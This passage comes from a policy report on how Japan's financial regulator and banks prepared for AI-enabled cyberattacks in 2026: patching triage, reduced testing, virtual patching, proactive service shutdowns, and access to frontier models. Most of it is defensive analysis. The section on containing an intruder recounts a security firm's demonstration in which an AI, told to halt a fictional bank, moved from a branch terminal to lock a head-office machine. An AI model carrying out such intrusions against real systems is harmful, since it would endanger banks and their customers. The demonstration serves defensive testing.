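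At a meeting a week later, on June 4, the FSA (金融庁, 2026) did tell the credit cooperatives about the request and gave them the link. The group had suggested taking about a month to carry out the measures, and nearly two weeks of that had passed. The cooperatives probably knew of the request already, since it was public and their association was a member of the group.

These notes record only the agency's side, not how the lenders answered or what they did afterwards. However, the notes also describe an earlier request, which offers a clue about how such requests fare. In September 2025 the FSA asked institutions of all sizes to do more against the criminal use of bank accounts, and it surveyed their progress in November and December. Since a January 2025 survey, institutions had improved at warning customers and analyzing cases. They had made only limited progress on tasks that required changes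 to their computer systems, such as spotting suspicious online transactions and blocking them in time. The agency urged the credit cooperatives and shinkin banks to discuss those tasks thoroughly with the operators of their shared systems. Nearly all the technical work in the short-term measures also requires changes to computer systems. The June notes do not mention a similar survey on the AI advice.

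Regional banks are larger than most cooperative lenders, but they too worry about the cost. Takaoka (髙岡, 2026), in *危険すぎるAI｢ミュトス｣登場で金融庁がシステム停止も認める方針転換！*, an article for the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, quoted an executive at a regional bank in the Hokuriku area who was unhappy to be told suddenly that systems may be suspended proactively, after years of hearing that they must never stop. The article also cites estimates that defensive measures could cost hundreds of billions of yen, and suggests that the expense might push regional banks into mergers. One anonymous executive does not represent the whole industry, but the complaint suggests that at least one bank experienced the working group's result as an instruction from above, even though two associations of regional banks sat in the group.

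In the October alert, supervisors ask each institution to respond in a way that suits its scale and character. During the 2025 administrative year, the FSA (金融庁, 2025) also set up an office dedicated to monitoring cooperative lenders. A lighter standard makes the request affordable for small institutions, but attackers will not adjust their efforts to a bank's size, and those who find a flaw in a shared system have no reason to spare its smaller users.

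### Project YATA-Shield

Four days after the working group first met, the government adopted a national package of cybersecurity measures called Project YATA-Shield. The National Cybersecurity Office led the work. The government had created this office in July 2025 by reorganizing an older center, according to the communications ministry's *サイバーセキュリティ政策の動向* (総務省). At the same time, it made every minister a member of the cybersecurity headquarters led by the prime minister.

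YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also alludes to the Yata no Kagami, the sacred mirror of Japanese tradition, because a mirror shows things as they are and the government wanted the country to see the threat accurately. This explanation comes from the office's overview, which the health ministry reproduced in *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* (厚生労働省).

The package covers 15 sectors of critical infrastructure, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The overview divides the work into two parts. The first is finding and repairing vulnerabilities, for which the government plans closer cooperation with foreign governments and large technology companies, warnings to software vendors, technical support from the AI Safety Institute, and research. The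 second concerns organizations that attackers might target and includes alerts, training and better protection of the government's own systems.

The second part includes a separate line on finance, covering "leading efforts in the financial sector" and their extension to other sectors. The line does not name the working group but almost certainly refers to it, since the group had begun work that same week. The government thus treated the banks as a trial run for other sectors, such as hospitals and power companies. If other ministries copy the group's format, they may also copy its closed discussions and seats for vendors.

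The group belongs to the FSA's coordination meeting. The National Cybersecurity Office takes part as a member, but the group does not answer to it. The FSA wrote in its May 22 request that it would act in line with the package while considering the special features of finance. It also referred the labour banks and credit cooperatives to the package in their meetings.

Banks received two sets of instructions within a week. On May 18, the Financial Services Agency (FSA) and eight other government bodies issued a joint alert asking managers at critical infrastructure operators to prepare for attackers who use AI and for a faster, larger flow of patches. The FSA's request followed that Friday. The two agree on most points, but the request goes into more detail about banks.

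The joint alert and the short-term measures differ on using AI for defense. The alert encourages organizations to use high-performance AI actively, and *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) likewise described the package as urging operators, agencies and software vendors to strengthen their defenses with advanced AI tools. The short-term measures don't include this advice, even though three AI developers helped to compile them. One plausible reason is that the working group was writing about what banks could do in roughly a month, and most banks had no access to the models.

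YATA-Shield also addresses software vendors directly, which the FSA could not easily do alone. The agency has authority over financial firms, and it reaches the makers of their software mostly through those firms or through voluntary bodies like the working group.

On July 31 the government's cybersecurity headquarters included the project in its annual plan, *Cybersecurity 2026*, and at the same meeting adopted uniform security standards for critical infrastructure, according to *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (Shimizu (清水) and Ishikawa (石川), 2026).

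## The group's advice on repairing many software flaws at once

On May 22, 2026, supervisors sent financial institutions the working group's advice with a covering letter. Five officials signed the Japanese text published by the Financial Services Agency (FSA). Three were the heads of the agency's strategy, markets and supervision bureaus, and the other two, Yanase of the FSA and Kamiyama of the Bank of Japan, had attended the coordination meeting four weeks earlier. According to the FSA's transcript, Katayama told reporters that morning that many vulnerabilities might be found in a short period and that a large volume of patches might follow. The first six of the nine measures are meant to help institutions handle such a surge.

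### Legal force

The letter is a request (*yōsei*). The officials cited no law as its basis, set no penalty for ignoring it and did not ask anyone to report back. Katayama said only that the FSA would "continue to encourage" institutions to respond quickly. In the Japanese text, the officials describe most of the measures as necessary, but two, cutting back on tests and sharing experience with other firms, only as desirable.

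The officials gave the timetable in a footnote. They expected institutions to "proceed with their responses" over roughly one month while monitoring what the AI developers were doing. A bank could read this as a deadline of about June 22 for finishing the work, or as a period for getting it properly under way. The second reading fits the wording better in both Japanese and English.

A bank that ignored the request would still risk trouble with its supervisor, the FSA, mainly after an incident. Banks must report system failures and intrusions to the FSA, which examines the underlying cause and the plan for preventing a repeat. If the cause was a patch left uninstalled for lack of staff, officials would presumably ask what the bank had done about the May letter.

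The standing rules date from October 2024, when the Financial Services Agency (FSA) moved cybersecurity from its general supervisory guidelines into separate ones, expanding 10 broad items to 175, according to the security company Trend Micro's *金融庁サイバーセキュリティガイドラインの要点は?* (2024). They apply to banks, insurers, securities firms, cryptocurrency exchanges and many other businesses. The FSA's *Guidelines on Cybersecurity for the Financial Sector* (2025), the English translation, covers governance, basic protections, incident response and supplier oversight, with more advanced measures for institutions whose failure would endanger the financial system.

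The FSA describes the guidelines as its supervisory expectations. They are not a statute either, but FSA staff use them when examining a bank's defenses. The May request leaves them in place and sets out what banks should do first. The group cited the British caveat about well-defended systems as a reason to adopt the guidelines' ordinary protections faster. The Japanese text calls the nine measures a stopgap, which the English translation softens to "immediate measures".

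### Management, priorities and neglected upkeep

Under the first measure, a bank's top executive treats frontier AI as a problem for the whole company, and the executives responsible for IT and security are directly involved in planning the response and checking progress. The group reasoned that IT departments cannot carry out the other measures alone. A head of IT usually cannot take engineers off a project that another division is waiting for, or approve a budget for night work.

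The FSA had reason to start with executives. In July it published an annual report on computer failures and defenses, *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポート* (金融庁, 2026), which includes the problems its staff had found since the guidelines came out. Some boards called cybersecurity a leading concern but did not regularly review their own defenses, or did so as a formality, without a real discussion of budgets and staff. At some firms, executives had not properly followed up when planned work fell behind and known problems stayed unresolved for a long time. Security staff at other firms had partly remedied this by describing each technical risk to executives in terms of what would happen to the business if an attacker got into that system.

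The second measure is to choose which services and systems to protect first. The group expected patching work to grow sharply and thought it unrealistic to enlarge IT departments much in a short time, so banks would have to focus their existing staff on the highest priorities. It gave top priority to systems that are reachable from the internet and support important services, such as internet banking. Attackers can target these systems from anywhere, and customers notice immediately when they stop working.

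Many banks cannot decide alone what to repair first. The FSA reported that more than nine in ten regional banks use a shared computing center. Vendors run 46 percent of those centers, and leading member banks run another 31 percent. A bank that uses a shared center has to agree on priorities with the operator and, in practice, with the other members.

The group wrote nearly all of the later technical measures for the priority systems only, so a system wrongly left off the list would miss most of them. The FSA's July findings suggest how this could go wrong. Some firms, citing a lack of resources, had left every part of their network without a direct internet connection out of their risk assessments. Others knew of serious flaws in important internal systems but left them unfixed, giving too little weight to the chance that an attacker would get past the outer defenses. An attacker who got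 in through an employee's laptop would then find internal systems with unfixed flaws. A bank has to set priorities, but it should not assume that a system left off the list is safe.

The third measure is to clear the technical debt in the priority systems, meaning the shortcuts and postponed upkeep that slow later work. The group advised banks to check what software each system contains and how its network is laid out, so that staff can tell immediately which machines need a new patch. It also advised them to install pending patches, close unneeded network ports (the openings through which a machine accepts connections), and delete surplus accounts with special privileges. Its final recommendation was to upgrade products that their makers no longer support, because those products will not get new patches.

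Firms have to do this work before the rush. A bank with an incomplete inventory spends the first hours after a flaw is announced searching for the affected software, while attackers may already be scanning for it. Engineers still installing old patches would also have less time for the new ones. The FSA found that some inventories omitted equipment they should have covered or lacked the details needed to manage vulnerabilities, and that some firms lacked adequate plans for replacing unsupported products.

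Regional banks may also have a growing amount of software to maintain, since each app or online service they add needs patching too. Upkeep of systems other than the core banking system rose from 31.4 percent of their IT costs in 2022 to 34.4 percent in 2025. New development meant to raise revenue or cut costs accounted for only 14.8 percent in 2025.

### Staff, contracts and the shared vendor

For the fourth measure, the group advised banks to revisit their project plans and consider borrowing people from other IT teams. It also told them to confirm that the vendors who install the patches have enough staff, and to find people for triage, which means judging which flaws are urgent. Triage needs its own staff because, unlike installation, it requires understanding both the flaw and the bank's systems well enough to say what an attacker could do with it.

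The group wrote about reassigning people but said little about hiring them, and the FSA's July report shows why. Regional banks had hired an average of 5.4 experienced IT specialists each over three years, and 59 of the 98 banks had hired three or fewer. In a separate survey of a small group of regional banks (about 18, judging by the percentages), 94 percent had trouble finding or training people with advanced skills, and 89 percent said their systems staff were aging. To find more people within a month, a bank in that position has to delay other work or pay an outside company.

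At least one large bank did both, according to *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣､AIが暴く脆弱性と大量パッチ* (北山, 2026), a Toyo Keizai article about banks' security departments. Over the summer, the bank transferred about 50 of its own employees to its cybersecurity department or gave them a second job there, and it brought in many more people from vendors and consulting firms. The department grew from about 300 people to about 500, so roughly 150 of the newcomers must have come from outside. Staff still complained that they were short of people.

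Banks can borrow staff from vendors as long as the vendors have people to spare, which the fifth measure addresses. The group advised banks to check that their maintenance contracts cover patching, state clearly who does what, and require the vendor to come in an emergency, even at night or on holidays. Such contracts often include a service level agreement, a promise about service quality that can set how quickly the vendor must act. Cloud providers, like the operators of shared systems, should also have to report whether they are meeting their patching targets.

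Better contracts do not increase the number of engineers available, though. A vendor can normally serve many banks with a modest staff because the banks need help at different times. When a flaw affects widely used software, they all need help on the same day.

A vendor might have 40 engineers looking after separate systems at 20 banks. If each patch takes two engineer-days per bank, ten patches would take the whole team half a day at one bank, but ten working days at all 20. If the vendor has promised every bank a repair within three days, it could meet that deadline for any one bank but not for all of them. Adding night work to every contract would help only slightly, because the same 40 engineers would have to do it.

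The group asked banks to make sure that vendors could meet their commitments even when many institutions needed patches at once. But a bank cannot see a vendor's other contracts, so it has to rely on the vendor's word. The FSA found that some firms checked their suppliers with yes-or-no questionnaires and did not ask for evidence when they should have. It also acknowledged that suppliers do not always give banks enough information about how they manage vulnerabilities. The vendor knows its total commitments, and the FSA could in principle add them up by asking all the banks. The group's request contains no plan for doing so and no rule about which bank a vendor should serve first when it cannot serve them all at once.

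The group advised banks to prepare for delays in patching. According to the Japanese text, a bank should have a process for cutting its list of patches further when the vendor is overloaded, and for risk acceptance, in which someone with the authority to decide formally agrees to leave a flaw unpatched for a time. This is sensible for each bank, but across the banking system, many banks might accept the same risk in the same week because they all depend on the same few companies.

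Shared systems ease the problem because the vendor's engineers do not have to repeat the work at every bank. The bottleneck is probably worst where one vendor has built a different system for each of its client banks.

### Why the severity score is not enough

The sixth measure is based on the assumption that banks will not manage to repair every flaw, even in their priority systems. Kashiwamura agreed that giving every flaw the same priority would be unrealistic, and suggested ranking flaws by the importance of the service, the likelihood of a successful attack, whether outsiders can reach the system, and whether the bank has another way to protect or replace it.

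Banks have mostly ranked flaws by whether an exploit already exists and by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates severity from 0 to 10. The base score reflects whether an attacker can use the flaw over a network, how difficult that is, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much damage follows. Users can also adjust the score for current threats and for their own systems, but this takes work, and organizations that rely on the published base score skip it.

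A bank should probably repair a flaw with a score of 6.5 on its internet banking site before one with a score of 9.8 on a machine that sits in a locked room with no connection to other systems. A typical 9.8 lets anybody on the network take full control of a machine without logging in, but an attacker would have to get into the room to reach this one, and may find little of value there. The 6.5 lets any user who has logged in read other customers' data. Its score is lower partly because the attacker needs an account, but this is a weak barrier on a banking site, since anyone who qualifies can open an account and criminals already steal logins in large numbers. The FSA's July report notes that thieves moved about 10.4 billion yen out of Japanese internet banking accounts in 2025, and that about 90 percent of that involved phishing, in which they trick customers into giving up their passwords.

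According to the Financial Services Agency's English text, attackers increasingly use low-scoring flaws, and frontier AI will probably speed up the trend. The group did not explain why, but one likely reason is that models like Mythos can combine flaws into a complete attack. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so an attacker can take control of a system through two or three flaws with middling scores, none of which is at the top of a bank's list. The group also warned that exploits might appear immediately after a patch comes out. A bank that waits for news of an exploit before acting could be too late.

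It therefore advised banks to judge each flaw by what it could do to their own services and by how likely an attack is to succeed. This is better than sorting by score, but slower, because each assessment needs an expert and an accurate inventory. Kitayama reported that the American government's vulnerability database had listed 57,908 flaws for the year by the end of August, already more than in all of 2025. Most of these will not concern any given bank, but the bank still has to identify the ones that do. The FSA's July report praised firms that link their inventories to vulnerability data automatically, which leaves experts free to assess the flaws that apply.

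### How much testing to give up

Testing a patch can take longer than installing it, so the group advised banks to consider reducing the tests within reason. It said they should weigh the risk that an insufficiently tested patch brings down a system against the risk that an attacker gets in during testing. The group also wanted top executives to understand in advance that less testing may mean more failures.

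Japanese banks have reasons to be careful when repairing software. Financial firms reported about 1,600 system failures to the FSA in the year to March 2026. Of those the firms had classified, 39.2 percent were software faults, while unauthorized access and attempts to overload systems made up 8.2 percent. In one case, a bank changed its systems to handle a new message format for foreign transfers without testing thoroughly enough whether the change would affect other functions. After the release, some transfers stopped and messages piled up.

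Software faults were almost five times as common as outside attacks. The comparison is a poor measure of harm, since a fault that stops some transfers for a morning counts the same as the theft of a customer database. It also predates Mythos. But it shows why banks test software thoroughly, and why they would not stop because of a threat they had only read about.

An invented example shows how the two risks trade off. A bank has 400 staff-days to test and install 200 patches. It can test each patch fully, which takes four staff-days, or use a reduced test, which takes two. For simplicity, a flaw stops being dangerous once the bank installs the patch for it.

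| | Full testing | Reduced testing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-days per patch | 4 | 2 |
| Patches installed | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that a patch causes a failure | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 4 |
| Flaws left open | 100 | 0 |
| Expected intrusions, at 3% per open flaw | 3 | 0 |
| Expected intrusions, at 0.5% per open flaw | 0.5 | 0 |

If every open flaw has a 3 percent chance of letting an attacker in, reduced testing leads to 3.5 more failures and three fewer intrusions than full testing. It is the better choice if an intrusion costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a failure (3.5 ÷ 3), and most banks would surely say that it does.

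Now suppose the bank ranks the flaws well, repairs the worst 100 and leaves the least dangerous, each with a 0.5 percent chance of exploitation. With full testing, the expected number of intrusions is then only 0.5. Reduced testing still causes 3.5 more failures, so it is better only if an intrusion does more than seven times as much harm as a failure. A theft of customer data may well be that much worse than an hour's outage, but this is no longer obvious.

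Ranking the flaws therefore cuts the expected intrusions under full testing from 3 to 0.5 without causing more failures. This is much of the reason a bank can justify continuing to test fully. If the average across all 200 flaws is 3 percent, the more dangerous half must average 5.5 percent, so a bank that ranked the flaws backwards and left that half open would face 5.5 expected intrusions. Reduced testing would then be better even if an intrusion did only two-thirds as much harm as a failure. A bank that trusts CVSS scores too much could make part of this mistake without noticing.

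The bank can also test some patches more fully than others. Two staff-days can turn one reduced test into a full one, which lowers the chance of a failure by 1.5 percentage points. The same two days can install one more patch with a reduced test, which closes a flaw but adds 2 points of failure risk. Choosing the extra patch over the fuller test therefore leaves the failure risk 3.5 points higher. The extra patch is worth installing when the chance of exploitation, multiplied by the cost of an intrusion, is greater than 3.5 percent of the cost of a failure. If an intrusion costs ten times as much as a failure, the cutoff is a 0.35 percent chance of exploitation. The bank should keep installing patches with reduced tests until the remaining flaws fall below the cutoff, then spend its leftover days on fuller tests where a failure would do the most damage.

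In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and frontier AI makes those for the least dangerous flaws especially doubtful. If AI tools raised the chance that these flaws would be exploited from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, the break-even point would fall from seven to about 2.3. The example also leaves out that a flaw stays open while staff test its patch. Both points favor shorter tests, but a failure at a shared computing center can stop dozens of lenders at once, so its operator has more reason than a single bank to test fully.

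A bank also has to consider how its supervisor will react. If the FSA punishes outages more severely than late patches, managers will keep testing patches even when the risks favor installing them sooner. South Korea's financial regulator exempted firms from sanctions for minor failures that happen while they install security patches, according to *"보안 패치 업데이트 서두를 수 있도록"...금융위, 미토스 대응 전산장애 면책* (박문수, 2026), a newspaper report. The Japanese request doesn't promise this. It acknowledges that failures may become more frequent, which a bank could quote in its defense, but it doesn't specify how the FSA would treat the first bank to suffer a serious one.

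### The one-month guideline

A month was more realistic for some measures than for others. A chief executive can put frontier AI on the agenda in a week, and a bank that knows its own systems can list the most important ones almost as quickly. Banks can also read their maintenance contracts within a month, but renegotiating them with a vendor whose other customers want the same terms would take longer. Banks could change their rules for ranking and testing patches in that time if they had people qualified to apply them.

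Clearing technical debt was the least realistic part. The agency had published its guidelines 19 months before the request, but in its monitoring since then it still found firms with incomplete inventories and no proper plans for unsupported products. Those firms were unlikely to fix these problems by late June. Upgrading an unsupported product can also mean changing the programs that depend on it, and this kind of work caused the failure in foreign transfers.

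Staffing could also take more than a month, as Kitayama's large bank shows, though it is only one unnamed example. Four months after the request, its staff still said they were too few, even though the bank had far more money and people than a regional bank. It had added people as the group recommended, but the work had grown too. Over the summer the bank installed more patches than it used to in an average year.

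Other regulators allowed more time. The European Central Bank gave large banks about four months, until October 31, to submit a plan, according to Computer Weekly's *European Central Bank demands AI security ’action plan’*. South Korea's supervisor gave firms from July to November to correct weaknesses in their basic IT controls and said it would consider lighter penalties for minor incidents at firms that did so properly, according to Lim's *금감원, AI 해킹 대비 부실 금융사 현장점검* (임우섭, 2026). Both deadlines came with more pressure than the Japanese one, because the European banks had to submit their plans and the Korean supervisor planned to inspect how the controls were working. The FSA asked for faster action but set no date for checking on it.

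There was still good reason to hurry, because the number of published vulnerabilities climbed steeply from May. A Japanese bank that spent until the end of October writing a plan would not have had one when the summer's patches arrived. A short deadline that banks only partly met may have left them better prepared than a comfortable one. But it could also have pushed some banks to show quick progress on paper, by naming a committee or collecting assurances from vendors, while the harder repairs waited.

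The FSA (金融庁) soon stopped mentioning the one-month period. On June 10, with more than half of it over, the FSA told the asset managers' association about the request and said it expected firms to move quickly, according to its notes of the meeting. The July report covers all nine measures but gives no timetable for any of them.

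## The group's advice for when repair fails: shielding and shutting down systems

A bank may be unable to patch a system in time because the software's maker has not written a patch yet, the maker no longer supports the product, or the bank cannot install the patch fast enough. For priority systems in this position, the working group's seventh measure lists other defenses, and the eighth is to prepare to switch the systems off.

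### Filtering traffic from the internet

The group began with virtual patching because it takes effect quickly. The bank leaves the flawed software as it is and puts a filter in front of it to block attempts to exploit the flaw. For a website, the filter is usually a web application firewall. For example, an attacker might be able to take over a banking site by typing 500 characters into the branch code field. Japanese branch codes have three digits, so a rule that rejects longer entries would stop the attack without inconveniencing customers. A company that runs the firewall as a cloud service can add the rule for all its clients at once.

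In a footnote to the Financial Services Agency's English text, the group gave two reasons why a virtual patch is only temporary. The filter protects only against traffic that passes through it, so an attacker who comes in through an employee's laptop or a vendor's maintenance line bypasses it. The rule may also stop working as attackers vary their code, for instance by writing the same harmful text in an encoding that the server understands and the filter does not. AI models probably make this worse, since they can try variants much faster than a person can. A broader rule catches more variants but also blocks more genuine customers. A virtual patch also does little against a zero-day, because someone has to know about a flaw before writing a rule for it.

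Bot controls stop programs that pose as customers. They detect signs such as hundreds of logins a minute from one address, or a browser that does not behave like a real one, then slow the visitor down or require a further check. They work well against crude mass scanning and criminals who try long lists of stolen passwords, but less well against an attacker who goes slowly, spreads requests over thousands of addresses or uses an AI agent to operate an ordinary browser. A bank also cannot block all automation, because some customers use budgeting apps that collect their balances.

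### Containing an intruder

The other tools in the seventh measure mostly limit what an attacker can do after getting in. In the Financial Services Agency's Japanese text, the group described virtual patching and bot controls as necessary but asked banks to pursue these internal defenses only "as far as possible". The difference probably reflects the one-month guideline, since a bank can rent a cloud filter within days but may need years to rearrange its network.

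Network segmentation divides a network into zones and lets each machine reach only the machines it needs. In a demonstration that the Japanese broadcaster TBS showed on August 31, the security company GMO Flatt Security told an AI to halt the business of a fictional bank, without giving it detailed instructions. Starting from a branch terminal, the AI found a relay machine connected to head office and locked a head office terminal within minutes. Proper segmentation would have let it reach fewer machines. But branches have to communicate with head office, so some connection has to stay open, and an attacker will look for it. The demonstration is weak evidence of how well a real bank would hold out, since the bank was invented and a company that sells security services supervised the test.

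Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The group recommended it for privileged accounts, which administrators use to change systems, because an intruder who has one can switch off other defenses. It does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw that gives control without logging in, or who takes over a session after the administrator has logged in. Accounts that programs use to communicate with one another need separate protection, because a program cannot use a physical key. The advice covers the bank's staff, not its customers, who lose money mainly through phishing.

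The last tool, endpoint detection and response (EDR), is software on individual computers that records what programs do and raises an alarm when their activity looks like an attack. It can detect an intruder whose tools nobody has seen before and cut the infected machine off from the network. It does not keep intruders out, and some old or specialized machines cannot run it.

GMO Flatt Security's chief technology officer said that an AI-driven attack can be over in minutes and is hard for defenders to notice. An analyst who opens the alert half an hour later would be too late to stop such an attack. The bank can let software isolate machines automatically, but then a false alarm may disconnect a healthy server during business hours.

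Attackers also try to disrupt the response to an incident while it is under way. In a June survey for Trend Micro's *Modern Bank Heists 2026* (2026), 67 percent of 46 security chiefs at financial firms reported this. The sample is small and Trend Micro sells security software, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. Banks still have reason to keep a way of communicating that does not depend on the network under attack.

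### Accepting the remaining risk

The group warned that these tools reduce risk but do not remove it. It asked banks to assess the remaining risk, called residual risk, and formally accept it where necessary. In the Japanese text, the group added that banks should consider how long patching will take when accepting this risk.

That detail is important because a small weekly risk adds up over time. Suppose a vendor needs six weeks to rewrite part of a loan application site, and the bank estimates that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting past the filter each week. The chance over the six weeks is about 6 percent. If the work slips to six months, the chance rises to about 23 percent, which is more than the executive agreed to when signing off on the six-week plan.

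A useful acceptance record would name the flaw, the temporary protection, the executive responsible and the date the permission expires. It should also state what would end the permission early, such as news that attackers have found a way around the filter. If the permission had no expiry date, institutions could use the procedure for flaws they never intend to repair. Customers bear part of the risk, but nobody asks them to accept it.

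### Preparing to stop on purpose

When an accepted risk becomes too large and the bank still cannot repair the flaw, it can take the service offline. Under the eighth measure, chief executives should assume that an attack may succeed despite every precaution. They should consider in advance whether to suspend priority services proactively, and the bank should set criteria and procedures for doing so. The group also asked banks to check their business continuity plans (how they would keep working during a disruption), procedures for dealing with customers and emergency contacts. Banks should also be ready to stop using another company's software if it turns out to have a critical flaw.

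The English text calls suspension a "contingency option". The Japanese text is narrower and refers to cases in which a bank has no choice but to stop. Neither text defines such cases, so each bank has to decide for itself what qualifies.

According to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*, the idea was in a draft that the working group discussed on May 20, two days before the request went out. The group also discussed a scenario in which attackers use Mythos to find far more flaws than a bank can patch. If the report is right about the date, the group met at least twice before issuing its advice, although the FSA's letter mentions only the May 14 session.

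This was a large change for Japanese banks, which had long made it a rule never to stop their systems. Osamu Terai, the working group's chair, told TBS in August that banks had to change their thinking because attacks had become so fast. He said that to protect customers' data and money, a bank should stop its system, make sure it is safe and then resume service. In September he told Kitayama that a temporary stop was the last means of protecting customers.

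Ryozo Himino, a former head of the FSA, had criticized the old rule before Mythos. He argued in *金融機関のシステム障害* ("System failures at financial institutions") that all computers break down and all programs have bugs, so demanding zero failures tends to produce strain somewhere, or pretense. He compared the alternative, resilience, to a tall building that sways in an earthquake instead of standing rigid. He thought this approach looked lenient but might actually be harder on banks. The eighth measure supports this view, because a bank that is allowed to shut down its systems has to work out when it would do so and how its customers would manage.

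### How a bank might decide

A hypothetical case shows what a bank would need to decide in advance. At 9 p.m. on a Saturday, a software maker announces a flaw in the program behind the bank's internet banking login page and promises a patch by 7 a.m. Criminals are already using the flaw elsewhere to get in without a password. The bank's firewall provider adds a blocking rule within half an hour, but at 10:15 the bank's staff see suspicious requests getting through.

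The bank needs a trigger for shutting down that people can recognize under pressure. It might shut down when outsiders can use a flaw without logging in, attackers are already exploiting it, no patch is available and the filter has failed. All four conditions are true at 10:15. A trigger based on the number of unpatched flaws would be simpler but worse, since a long list may contain nothing urgent. If the trigger is too sensitive, criminals could shut the bank down by faking the signs of an attack.

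Any trigger for a suspension depends on a comparison of costs. Suppose a theft through the flaw would cost the bank 5 billion yen. A suspension costs 100 million yen for extra call staff and safety checks, plus 10 million for each hour of lost business, or 200 million for ten hours. If a suspension would prevent the theft, it is worthwhile when the chance of a theft in those ten hours is above 4 percent (200 million ÷ 5 billion). On a weekday when companies pay salaries, an hour offline might cost 50 million yen, which would raise the threshold to 12 percent, so the same warning could justify a suspension on a Saturday night but not on a payday.

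The group wants chief executives to think about suspension in advance, but it did not say who should give the order during an attack. If an attack can spread in minutes, a bank cannot wait to assemble its board. It would be better for a duty officer to stop the service under the agreed criteria and tell the chief executive immediately afterwards. The decision to restart is less urgent and can go to someone more senior. The group said that preparations for suspension also apply to shared and cloud systems. Banks that share a system have to agree with its operator beforehand whether one bank can disconnect alone or the operator must stop the service for everyone.

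A bank that shuts down a system also has to tell its customers. For ordinary maintenance, it can choose the time and warn them. South Korea's K Bank scheduled a system update for late on a weekend night and asked customers to make loan repayments and property payments beforehand, according to DigitalToday. It kept its lines open for reporting lost cards and phone scams. In an emergency, a bank cannot give days of warning, but it can keep those lines open and write the announcement in advance.

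The bank can also explain the policy to customers long before using it. One Japanese shinkin bank's notice warned internet banking customers that it would suspend use if it detected suspicious access and contact them afterwards, on the next business day if the suspension came at night or on a weekend. That delay may be tolerable when a bank blocks a single customer, but not when it shuts down the whole service. The bank in the example should announce the shutdown immediately on a page hosted separately from the banking site. It should also tell customers that it will not send them a login link, because criminals could use the shutdown as a pretext for phishing.

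At 10:15 on a Saturday night, the branches are closed, so customers can use only cash machines, cards and the telephone. These are enough for most people until morning, but not for a company that has to send an urgent payment. The bank can reduce the harm by processing transfers it has already accepted, provided the systems behind them have not been compromised, and by waiving charges for payments that the stop delays. An online bank without branches can offer customers fewer alternatives.

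The bank should not reopen as soon as it installs the patch at 7 a.m., because an intruder may have got in between 9 p.m. and 10:15 p.m. and left another way back in that the patch does not close. Staff first have to search the records for signs of entry, replace any passwords or keys the intruder could have copied, and test the service. The bank could then let people see their balances before it allows transfers again, and admit customers gradually so that a rush of logins does not cause a second outage. If the search takes until noon, the suspension will have lasted almost 14 hours instead of the roughly nine the bank expected, so it needs to warn customers in advance that this could happen.

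### The bankers' warning and the risk of alarm

In June, Masahiko Kato, the president of Mizuho Bank and chair of the Japanese Bankers Association, told reporters that banks might proactively suspend some services, such as ATMs, to protect customers' assets. Reuters reported his remarks on June 18 in *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News. The story also lists online banking among the services that might be suspended, though Kato's quoted words mention only ATMs. It describes no guidance for customers, and adds that some security specialists considered the general reaction to Mythos overblown.

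ATMs are a surprising example because people cannot reach them over the internet as they can a banking website. Kato may have been thinking of criminals who get into the systems that authorize withdrawals, since a bank cannot get cash back once a machine has paid it out. But customers would also need ATMs if internet banking stopped. A bank that suspended both on a weekend would leave many people without access to their money, which is the situation most likely to frighten them.

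The case for a planned shutdown is that its harm is easier to undo than the harm from an attack. A bank can reopen a website, but it cannot make stolen customer data private again. It can also explain a planned shutdown, whereas after a successful attack it may not know for days what it has lost. A bank can also limit a shutdown to some of its systems. During a wave of attacks in early October, South Korean banks took weakly protected secondary websites offline, the news agency Yonhap reported.

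But depositors who cannot log in may doubt the bank's explanation and withdraw their money as soon as they can. Suppose, in the invented case, that a suspension has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a run that costs 500 billion yen. That adds 500 million yen to the suspension's expected cost and raises the threshold for stopping from 4 percent to 14 percent. But a theft could also start a run, and would probably be more likely to. If that chance is 1 in 50, it adds 10 billion yen to the expected cost of a theft, and the threshold falls back to about 4.7 percent. So fear of a run is a good argument against stopping only if a stop would alarm people nearly as much as a theft, which seems unlikely for a short stop that the bank has explained in advance.

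Suspending service at one bank may also shift attacks to another with the same flaw, and that bank's customers may ask why it is still open. If many banks suspend service together, people and companies cannot just switch to a different one, and missed payments spread. Because the first bank to stop will look the weakest, each may wait for another to go first, and all of them may stay open too long. A joint announcement naming the faulty software would spare any one bank the embarrassment, but criminals would also learn where to look.

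The group asked each institution to set its own criteria and did not say who would coordinate if several met them on the same night. The FSA and the Bank of Japan are best placed to do this because they can see more of the system than any single bank. Coordination may be needed in practice, since by September, according to Kitayama, people working on bank security felt that a proactive suspension could come at any time.

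## How Japan's banks gained access to the AI models

The working group wrote its advice mainly for banks that wait for others to find flaws and publish patches. A bank with access to a frontier model can search its own software for flaws before an attacker does. The megabanks were already asking the US government for access to such a model when the group first met.

### Bessent's promise

Officials from the three megabanks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on May 12, 2026, during his visit to Japan. The US side signaled that it would look favorably on giving the banks access to Claude Mythos, Jiji Press reported. The Japanese government had also pressed for access.

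Katayama described a firmer commitment in the Financial Services Agency transcript of May 22. She said Bessent had told her directly that Japan's government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks. He then assured Prime Minister Takaichi that he would provide it as quickly as possible. *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, May 13) gave the same timetable, citing a person with direct knowledge of the matter. The banks declined to comment. Several American banks already had the model, so the Japanese banks were trying to catch up.

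The US Treasury gave the date for access to Mythos, although the model belongs to Anthropic. Katayama later called access a transaction between private parties, "even if the government is taking a leading role", according to a Financial Services Agency transcript of June 2. At the G7 finance meeting in Paris on May 18, she urged like-minded countries to ensure they all had access to frontier models. She said afterwards that none of the other countries had taken a particularly negative view of this, according to the agency.

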